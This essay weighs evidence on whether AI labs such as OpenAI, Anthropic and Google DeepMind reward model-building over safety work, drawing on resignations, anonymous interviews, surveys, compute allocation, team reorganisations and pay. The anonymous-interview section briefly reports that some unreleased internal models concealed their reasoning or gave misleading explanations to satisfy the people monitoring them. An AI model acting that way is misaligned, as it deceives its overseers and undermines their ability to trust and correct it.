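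Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, three weeks before the Reuters report. In a social media thread, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). He thinks Anthropic is racing to reach superintelligence first because it believes it is the only responsible lab, as Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

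Coxon was in a position to hear colleagues at Anthropic explain their hurry. His claim that their belief causes the race is an interpretation, although it agrees with Daniel Kokotajlo's account of how AI executives think. Coxon's exact job would affect how much weight he deserves on the question of rewards, but news reports call him only a researcher. If he worked on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, he belonged to the group that labs supposedly celebrate, and it would be hard to attribute his criticism to feeling undervalued. His reported remarks address the danger of the race but not who gets the credit inside the companies.

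### David Robinson and the missing safety engineers

David Robinson's account is more detailed. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead.

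He objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He told the American radio network NPR that this had worked well for chatbots, in an interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). A company can correct a chatbot's bad answer, but some of the actions agents take in the world may be impossible to undo. Robinson's model is the airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. That kind of redundancy would require careful planning before each launch, but OpenAI, he wrote, "sprints from one launch to the next".

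Robinson also said that, as far as he was aware, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of protecting the financial system from collapse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who favours slowing AI development, quotes the passage in his newsletter, thezvi, and adds that to his knowledge Anthropic and Google don't hire such experts either. OpenAI could refute Robinson's statement by naming one such person, but its published reply doesn't mention hiring. A spokesperson said that OpenAI makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

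This gives the complaint some support, because a lab can't celebrate safety engineers if it employs none. But Robinson thinks the need for such people is new, because the systems of six months earlier were much less dangerous. OpenAI may therefore have been slow to notice the change without having undervalued safety engineers.

Other parts of his account fit the complaint less well. He praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", according to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The published extracts from his essay don't describe anyone losing a promotion or a bonus for objecting to a launch. He mainly blames speed. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but that the pace made this nearly impossible.

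He also told Ezra Klein in an interview that alignment is a scientific problem, and that the obstacle is not knowing how to solve it rather than a lack of resources or effort. If that is right, better rewards for safety researchers would help only as far as they led to discoveries, and slow progress on alignment is poor evidence that labs reward it too little.

Robinson is a good witness in some respects. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes him as an outsider to Silicon Valley, neither a programmer nor a data scientist, who joined OpenAI in 2023 with doubts about both AI enthusiasts and prophets of doom. He saw a good deal of how launches happen because he dealt with the teams building the models and explained their work to the public, but he probably saw less of how managers elsewhere in the company decided on pay and promotion. Financial Express's *‘Not nearly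 careful enough’* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI's recent failures "typical of the industry", but his own experience was of one company.

Joshua Achiam, who had worked with Robinson, accepted the core of his argument. Achiam had spent about nine years at OpenAI and had led a team on alignment with the company's mission. Mowshowitz calls him an OpenAI employee, but he had left in July, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). He agreed that professional safety engineering had not become established in AI safety, and said that organisational practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. He described Robinson as sober and collaborative, with no fixed opinions about existential risk. Because Achiam knew both the company and Robinson, his account is useful corroboration on working practices, but it does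 not cover whether OpenAI had rewarded the wrong people.

Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Achiam said that Musk had once called him a jackass in front of others when he urged caution during a heated argument over AI safety. Several colleagues, including Dario Amodei, thanked him and gave him a golden statue of a jackass, with an inscription telling him to keep being one for safety, according to 莊, in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The story shows that staff can honour a colleague's caution even when a powerful person ridicules it. It's a single incident, though, and praise from colleagues doesn't decide who gets a team or a promotion.

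### The anonymous interviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees who stay at a lab often talk to reporters only anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" after the attack on Hugging Face. On 24 November, Axios followed with a much larger report, based on more than two dozen interviews with people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026), employees at both companies worried that some unreleased models were too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders were too intent on winning the race to care.

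The sources were most specific about the models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026) reports that some internal systems had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. People working on the tests could have seen this firsthand.

Their comments about executives were less direct. Employees feared that leaders would put profits before safety, which is a prediction. Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються, що нові моделі ШІ можуть стати надто* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that several also said executives were losing their sense of the scale of the risk. Both remarks suggest that staff who urge caution feel they have too little influence, but neither compares their treatment with that of colleagues who build models.

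The figure "more than two dozen" also needs some care, because the interviews covered two companies and a person familiar with a debate need not be an employee. Readers can't tell how many of the sources expressed the fear about profits. Some sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted all training of new models to stop. An executive who refused to stop training would therefore disappoint some of the worried employees and have the support of others.

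The companies answered this time. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026). If the delay happened because employees asked for it, they got, at least once, the reward that people urging caution probably want most: the company acting on what they say. The reports don't reveal who asked for the delay or how the company treated them afterwards.

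### People who liked working there

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year and published a mostly friendly description of the company. Unlike the known Palisade speakers, he worked on a product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees in a year, and staff could start projects without asking permission, according to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny* (2025). His team built and released Codex in seven weeks, often working past 11 p.m. and on weekends.

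In his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen wrote that safety was a bigger part of the company than outsiders might guess. He said that many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that OpenAI published too little of their work. His account is a fair challenge to the view that OpenAI ignores safety, but he observed those teams from another part of the organisation, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

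He also wrote that, in his experience, OpenAI promoted people mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that polish and office politics counted for little. He meant this as praise, and the standard probably does suit engineers. But Kerr's point about visible work applies here, because an employee whose best idea is to postpone a launch has nothing comparable to carry out. A company could apply the standard fairly and still promote builders faster, although French-Owen didn't draw that conclusion.

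His account and Robinson's agree on the pace of work at OpenAI. Because one man enjoyed the sprint and the other resigned over it, their reports of that pace are hard to dismiss as complaints by disappointed safety staff.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" has defended iterative deployment, the method that Robinson attacked. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, had said he regretted helping to spread the idea, and roon replied that it had been "a massive success". He argued that if it has now become too dangerous to make models much larger, people will have learned that through iterative deployment.

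Brundage accepted part of this. He wrote that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn without it, but that releasing a product with flaws they already know about teaches them little and only speeds up shipping. He conceded that people use the term for very different things, and said his real regret was that it had given licence to sloppiness, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. The disagreement bears on whom a lab should celebrate. If a launch reveals dangers while they are still small, the people who launch it are contributing to safety, and praising them doesn't detract from caution. This defence doesn't work if somebody had pointed out the dangers before the launch.

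Mowshowitz sees considerable effort at Anthropic to maintain a safety culture, especially when he talks with technical staff, but he thinks even they greatly underestimate how hard the problem is. He has also met employees who expect to muddle through because they believe Anthropic is better run than its competitors. He doesn't work there, and his impressions come from the people who talk to him, but the confidence he describes resembles what Coxon described from the inside.

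### How little comes from Google DeepMind

The Axios interviews covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Leike, Robinson, Achiam and French-Owen all described OpenAI. There is very little public testimony about Google DeepMind beyond that of the people in the Palisade videos, who include one of the main witnesses.

That witness is Neel Nanda, who was interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. He ran Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out how AI models reach their answers. He had joined expecting to do research on his own, but the team's leader stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over. He was 26 at the time of the interview and had no doctorate. Nanda attributes much of his career to luck, but the company evidently gave a young safety researcher real responsibility early on.

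He argued that good safety work usually makes a model more useful. He defined the goal of safety as a model that does what people want, and customers want that too. They don't want a system that invents facts or scores well on a task without really doing it. He would criticise safety research that had no route to being useful, except for evaluations (tests of what a model can do), which he said help in a different way.

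If Nanda is right, companies have commercial reasons to reward much safety work, and the complaint in the videos is too pessimistic about that work. A technique that stops a model from inventing facts, for example, also improves the product. His reasoning doesn't extend to people who urge caution, because an argument for holding a model back for three months earns the company nothing. Evaluations fall in between, since a test may reassure customers or give the company a reason to delay.

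The other witness is Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned over Google DeepMind's contract with the Pentagon. Turner said the contract lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and broke the promise Google made when it bought DeepMind. He told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026) that people well known inside Google for caring about the ethics of AI "largely didn't act". He could see whether prominent colleagues objected openly, but might easily have missed a private objection. Their silence would support the idea that the company discourages caution only if they feared for their positions, and they may equally have supported the contract or thought protest was useless.

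In a February 2025 memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products", according to NBC Los Angeles. Employees who read that would hardly expect their leaders to praise them for proposing another restriction. But Brin was mocking products that fuss over their users, and a person can dislike those and still want careful tests for catastrophic risks. One memo and two researchers are far too little evidence to establish how Google DeepMind treats people who urge caution.

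### Surveys that ask about other things

A survey could reach employees who would never resign in public or call a reporter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who have concerns, has surveyed staff at frontier labs. Nathan Labenz summarised the results when he interviewed its founder, Karl Koch, on his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution (*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, 2025).

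| Subject of the question | Result, as Labenz summarised it |
|---|---|
| Whether the company has an internal whistleblowing policy | Most did not know |
| Confidence in judging whether something they saw is a serious concern | About half lacked it |
| Confidence that regulators would understand a concern and act on it | All lacked it |
| Naming an organisation that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% could not |
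| Whether companies should publish their whistleblowing policies | All said they should |

Labenz's summary gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate, and unanimous results need both. If a share p of all lab staff disagreed with a statement, the chance that n randomly selected people would all agree with it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 10 respondents, this chance stays above 5% as long as no more than about a quarter of staff disagree. With 100 respondents, no more than about 3% can disagree. So depending on the size of the sample, a result of "100%" could occur even if a substantial minority of staff disagree, or only if almost none do. The people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are also not a random sample. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, took his concerns about the testing to the company's board and then lost his place in the programme. He also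 donates to the initiative.

None of these results concerns praise, pay or promotion. The first is still relevant to safety culture, because employees who don't know of any formal channel for raising concerns will probably go to their manager and run into the same difficulties as at Boeing.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. AI researchers work in universities and many kinds of company, so this was not a survey of lab staff specifically. It also asked about pace rather than rewards, and a researcher who wants the whole industry to slow down may still feel well rewarded.

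To test the Palisade complaint, somebody would have to ask both builders and safety staff at a particular lab about specific events, such as whom management thanked after the last launch, and what happened to the last person who asked for a delay. Most of them would also have to answer. Suppose the survey goes to 3,000 employees and 600 reply, of whom 420 say that the lab celebrates builders more. That is 70% of the replies. But the other 2,400 might all disagree or all agree, so the share among all staff could be anything from

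420 / 3,000 = 14%

to

(420 + 2,400) / 3,000 = 94%

A lab could get a much better response than an outside group, although its employees might then worry about who would read their answers.

### Money, law and who speaks

After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. One joked that people discover their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on the reaction. Disclosure would be useful, but it might not support the sceptics' case. Criticism is more believable from a former employee who still owns shares and would lose money if their value fell, while one who has sold everything can speak frankly without that risk. Wealth may explain why people wait until they leave to speak,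 but it is no reason to think their claims are false.

Current employees have more to lose by speaking out than those who have left. Harris told Perrigo that many of the people who confided in Gladstone thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling of sensitive information, which may have made other employees more guarded, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

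The law offers limited help to employees who want to speak out. Koch described American protection for whistleblowers as a patchwork, and expected European protection to cover the EU's AI Act from August 2026. Even strong whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, and celebrating a launch is legal. Under confidentiality agreements, a former employee can usually call a lab's culture broken without legal risk, but may be unable to describe the meeting that led them to think so. The public therefore hears many general judgements but few of the incidents needed to check them.

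Testimony deserves some confidence when people with different jobs and opinions report the same thing. The best example is their reports of hurry. Leike's criticism in 2024 and the CNBC interviews in 2025 agree with Robinson's account on this, and French-Owen is the most useful witness because he enjoyed working at OpenAI. However, the critics aren't entirely independent. Robinson wrote that he agreed with others who had recently left and that a resignation like his had become a cliché, so he knew what they had said before he wrote his own account.

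There is much less evidence that labs celebrate model-building more than safety work. Leike came closest to alleging it, and French-Owen's remark on promotion suggests a plausible way it could happen, but most of the others were talking about speed, danger or influence. It is reasonable to infer that a company in a hurry admires the people who help it go faster, but this is still an inference, and Achiam's statue is a small reminder that colleagues don't always share their leaders' priorities.

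These accounts also cannot establish how many employees feel undervalued for urging caution. Even if all thirty anonymous sources worked at OpenAI, they would be 1% of the 3,000 people it employed in 2025. The other 99% might agree with them or might not have considered the question.

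## Pay, staff and computing power given to safety work

How a lab divides its chips, staff and money among competing projects doesn't depend on who agrees to an interview, so it is a useful check on the testimony. However, the labs disclose little about it. Most of the public information concerns OpenAI, and some of the most important details came from anonymous sources.

### The 20% promise

AI researchers need computing power to train and test the models they study, and a lab's leaders decide who gets it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and then its chief scientist. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a vast scale, which would take a great many chips. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've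 secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment problem. Its existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT would continue separately.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Sutskever and Leike had already resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

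OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for extra chips. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

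The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five are right, the team suffered partly because its leader lost a power struggle, which is little evidence of how OpenAI valued safety research in general. The other account fits the Palisade complaint better, since it implies that the company gave the work low priority even while a co-founder was arguing for it.

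Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was to be calculated, which one source told Kahn the company never made clear. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. The promise also referred to the computing power of 2023, and OpenAI's capacity has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts it at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The comparison below of the possible readings assumes that the 2023 figure is what OpenAI had "secured".

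| Reading of the promise | H100 equivalents set aside | Time OpenAI's whole 2025 capacity would need to supply the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20,600 throughout | About 18 days |
| 5% in each of four years | 5,150 throughout | About 4 days |
| 1% in each of the first three years, 17% in the fourth | 1,030, then 17,510 | About 4 days |

The first row, for example, comes to 20,600 × 4 = 82,400 chip-years, and 82,400 / 1,700,000 of a year is about 18 days. These figures are rough because Epoch AI's 2023 estimate may not match the month of the promise, and "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

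On the last reading, a team that received 1% in its first year had no grounds for complaint, but few people who read the announcement would have understood it that way. A better defence is that OpenAI pledged the computing power to a problem rather than a team. It called the Superalignment team its main bet but expected many others to contribute, and Kahn's sources were describing only that one team. The four-year period also runs until July 2027. By 2025, even the most generous reading required only about 1.2% of OpenAI's capacity, so the company could have started keeping the promise since then without much difficulty. It doesn't appear to have published figures that would settle the question.

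### Why a small share may still be a fair one

Falling short of 20% doesn't prove that OpenAI gave safety researchers less than their colleagues. The company had about 1,000 employees in 2024, going by French-Owen's account of its growth, so the Superalignment team made up roughly 2.5% of the staff. The promise would have given each member eight times the company average:

20% / 2.5% = 8

The team could therefore have received less than half of the computing power OpenAI had promised and still had more per person than the rest of the company. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because it counts lawyers and salespeople, who don't train models. If only 300 of the 1,000 people needed chips for research, the team was about 8% of that group, and the promised 20% was still 2.4 times an equal share.

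Computing needs also differ, since training a large model can occupy a huge number of chips for weeks, while someone studying how a finished model reaches its answers may need far fewer. The refused requests are stronger evidence than the team's overall share because they show that its members wanted more than they got. But Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused similar requests from people building models, and if it refused most of those too, the reason was a shortage of chips.

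OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and a little under $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to Financial Times figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If 3% of the research budget, or $570 million, went to safety and 3% of the researchers worked on it, the company would be spending the average amount on each safety researcher. If 6% of the researchers worked on safety, it would be spending half the average. Outsiders would need both percentages to tell whether OpenAI spends less per researcher on safety than on other research, and neither seems to be public.

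One known figure is the $7.5 million OpenAI gave to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. That equals about 0.04% of the company's research and development spending in 2025, but a gift to outsiders is not evidence of how it treats its own staff. OpenAI said when it announced the grant that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. This is a good argument for keeping the grant modest, and it also makes it more important how OpenAI divides its chips internally.

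### What the labs have disclosed since

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described an expanded system that watches the company's models for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated the computing power needed at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than training it. The resemblance to the 20% figure in OpenAI's 2023 promise is a coincidence. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would require about another 2% of the total.

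That is a real expense, since the same chips could run experiments. But it is part of the cost of operating powerful models, and safety researchers can't spend it on their own ideas. A lab could spend this money well and still ignore its safety researchers.

OpenAI also said that it was moving safety and alignment projects into its new, more secure research environments first, while many other projects had to wait, particularly those using Astra, a powerful model it had not yet released. This is the clearest disclosed case of OpenAI giving safety work preference over other research, although it happened after an embarrassing failure and the company didn't say how many chips were involved.

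On 7 August OpenAI had tightened its restrictions on Astra because of early evidence that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some figures for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the drop. If Astra-class models had been using A chips and other models O, then

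0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

which makes O about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of these chips, and the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI commented that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive. Some of those uses may have been alignment research, which the figures can't rule out because they sort the chips by model and not by purpose. A lab that wanted to favour safety work could promise it first claim on any chips a restriction frees, but OpenAI didn't describe such a rule. Researchers whose project is on hold apparently find something else to run, which must make restrictions easier for them to accept but doesn't give safety staff more computing power.

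It is even harder to tell how Google DeepMind divides its computing power. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind and OpenAI probably led the industry in computing power in 2025, but an estimate for a whole lab doesn't show how much its safety researchers receive. Pichai's decision to put frontier development ahead of some cloud customers also concerns the lab's total. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have made a public promise like OpenAI's that journalists could check, and it may look better than OpenAI partly for that reason.

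### The teams OpenAI dissolved or moved

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it folded the work into its wider research division. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Leike in a reply that they favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on making much more powerful future models safe, and wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities", Kahn reported. Critics saw this as further proof that OpenAI was not serious about safety. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical but considered the case for no longer separating safety researchers from their colleagues.

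That case depends on the researchers staying. Fortune (2024) reported on OpenAI's loss of researchers concerned with the safety of AGI, or AI as capable as any person, and named eight people who left after Leike and Sutskever, including John Schulman, another co-founder. A company loses the knowledge of researchers who resign, even if it can quickly move their projects to another department.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, later in 2024. Rosie Campbell described the closure in court in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said members could look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her concentrate on the work she wanted to do. She also testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would be disbanded. That team had reportedly been dissolved several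 months earlier, so either part of it had survived or she conflated two events. Her account shows that offering employees other jobs protects their income but may not protect the work they were doing. She was less able to explain why management had made the decision.

OpenAI also had a Mission Alignment team, which it created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It disbanded the team early in 2026, moved the seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team had a broader purpose than alignment research. Some lists of OpenAI's disbanded teams suggest that its closure was a cut in safety research, which overstates the loss.

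In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice president. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason to worry about this, because an executive who answers for both research and safety may concentrate on whichever is easier to measure. But that executive can also order changes to training, which a head of safety without control over training can only request.

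### What happened to Preparedness

The most disputed reorganisation came a few weeks later. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. Its leadership was already unsettled. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that an employee, Agarwal, had been leading the company's Safety Advisory Group for two months and was in effect running all its safety governance. A former employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures had been hard to find even inside the company, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

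In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its duties, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The Financial Times relied on "multiple people familiar with the move", as quoted in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article from the campaign group ControlAI.

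OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

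Both sides describe separate people in charge of separate risks, so they are closer than their statements suggest. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI named a common superior for them, which partly answers the worry that nobody would consider all the risks together. Before the denial, OpenAI had described the change as streamlining. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

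The team had no veto even before the reorganisation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The team influenced this process by producing the assessments that the group's advice depends on. Splitting up the team could make those assessments less consistent or less independent, even if the formal procedure stayed the same.

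### Neglect or spreading the work

Companies dissolve specialist teams for opposite reasons, and outsiders can't tell which applies from the announcement alone. A central safety group may write careful reports that the people training the models never read. If its members join the training teams, they can notice problems earlier and persuade colleagues to fix them. The Next Web makes this case for the Preparedness change and notes that many security departments have done the same. But a safety researcher in a product team reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, and the work may gradually shrink to whatever helps that launch.

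What happens afterwards is more informative. If management is spreading the work, most of the researchers should stay and keep doing it, with roughly the same resources and someone senior enough to act on their findings. By this standard, Superalignment looks more like neglect, because its leaders resigned, other researchers followed, and there is no public sign that the promised computing power went to the teams that took over its work. The Preparedness staff seem to have stayed, and named people are responsible for their duties. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in early August because of its cyber abilities, so someone was still assessing such abilities after the change. Later assessments will be a better test, because this one may have drawn on work the team did before July.

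Departures from OpenAI's safety teams are hard to interpret because executives elsewhere in the company left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams, including Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in roughly the first eight months of 2026, a figure The Next Web repeats. Brad Lightcap, a former finance and operating chief, was one of them, and Denise Dresser announced that she was leaving after eight months as chief revenue officer. OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app. Safety staff would have a distinctive grievance only if they left, or lost their teams, more often than comparable colleagues, and nobody has published the numbers needed to check this.

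Only parts of OpenAI's safety headcount are known, such as the 25 people remaining in Superalignment and the seven in Mission Alignment. Even OpenAI would find a total hard to define, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and product development. A headcount will be less informative if OpenAI spreads more of its safety work across other teams.

The careers of Nanda, Phuong and Turner suggest that Google DeepMind has had several specialist safety groups, but they don't show how many people these groups employ or whether they have grown as fast as the teams that build Gemini. There have been fewer reports of dissolved safety teams at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, perhaps because the company is more stable or because it has had fewer leaks.

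### The special awards of August 2025

The best public evidence on pay counts against a simple reading of the Palisade complaint that AI labs reward model-building over safety work. The day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman announced special awards for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of the staff, covering researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling (making models larger) and safety. NDTV reported that top researchers would receive several million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands, in quarterly payments over two years. Employees could take the money in cash, stock or both.

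OpenAI chose to include safety staff in an award scheme that excluded two thirds of the company, though it could easily have rewarded only the people building its models. However, the announced amounts varied by role and seniority, and they don't show whether a safety researcher received as much as an equally senior colleague who trained models. The awards were also for technical staff, so a policy researcher like Campbell would probably not have qualified, even though such a researcher's job may include arguing for caution.

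*OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Altman attributed the awards to "movement in the market". He was paying people partly to keep competitors from hiring them. The awards are therefore weaker evidence of esteem than they first appear, but they suggest that OpenAI thought its safety staff were worth keeping and that other companies might want them. Scandinaro's move from Anthropic a few months later shows that companies do compete for senior safety staff.

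### Scarcity and preference

If a lab pays model-builders more than safety researchers, that doesn't necessarily mean it values them more. Suppose OpenAI thinks a model-builder and a safety researcher are each worth $4 million a year, but competitors would pay the model-builder $3 million and the safety researcher $2 million. OpenAI could keep both by paying slightly more than those offers, so the model-builder would earn about $1 million more even though OpenAI values them equally.

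Something like this is plausible, because competitors are especially eager to hire people who can build the next generation of models. Fortune (2026) gives that competition as the likely reason for OpenAI's stock awards, which averaged $1.5 million per employee and equalled about 46% of its revenue. Safety researchers who will work only for a lab they trust may also have less bargaining power, because they have fewer rival offers and a manager who knows this can pay them less.

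Scarcity doesn't entirely excuse the labs, however. The outside offers come mostly from other AI companies, and their size depends on what those companies want. If every lab valued model-building above safety, each could truthfully say that it was only matching the market, but that defense would come close to conceding the complaint, which is about AI labs in general.

Computing power is better evidence of a lab's own preferences than pay. A competitor's job offer can force OpenAI to raise a salary, but OpenAI decides how to divide its chips among its researchers. Competition may still affect that decision, since some chips may go to researchers who would otherwise leave for a company that has more of them.

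### Job advertisements

Advertised salaries are a poor way to compare pay for safety work and model-building at OpenAI, because they would leave out most of the pay. Suppose the company advertised two research jobs at the same level, one in safety and one in training models, each with a salary of $400,000. If the safety researcher also received the average $1.5 million in stock and the model-builder received $3 million, their total pay would be $1.9 million and $3.4 million, so the model-builder would receive almost 80% more.

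The error can also run the other way. If the training job offered a salary 20% higher, at $480,000, and both people received $1.5 million in stock, the total gap would be only about 4%:

(480,000 + 1,500,000) / (400,000 + 1,500,000) ≈ 1.04

These salaries are invented, but the average stock award is large enough for the problem to arise in practice. That average covers the whole company, and a typical researcher may get much more or much less. Advertised pay ranges are also often wide, and two jobs with the same title can require different experience.

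Safety jobs are hard to match with model-building jobs, as OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness shows. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a senior post in the Safety Systems organisation. The person hired would lead the technical strategy for the Preparedness Framework, develop threat models and test for dangerous capabilities, working with research, policy and product teams. The nearest model-building equivalent might be the head of a major training programme, but that person would probably manage a different number of people and a much larger computing budget. Any of these differences between the jobs could account for a difference in pay.

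### Promotion

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to publish its criteria for promoting researchers. French-Owen's statement that OpenAI promotes people who have good ideas and carry them out is one engineer's impression, and Nanda's rise at Google DeepMind is a single case. A proper comparison would follow people who joined at the same level in the same year, including those who later left, and record how long each took to reach the next level. Otherwise, a lab whose frustrated safety researchers had left would seem to promote safety researchers quickly, because the data would include only the successful ones.

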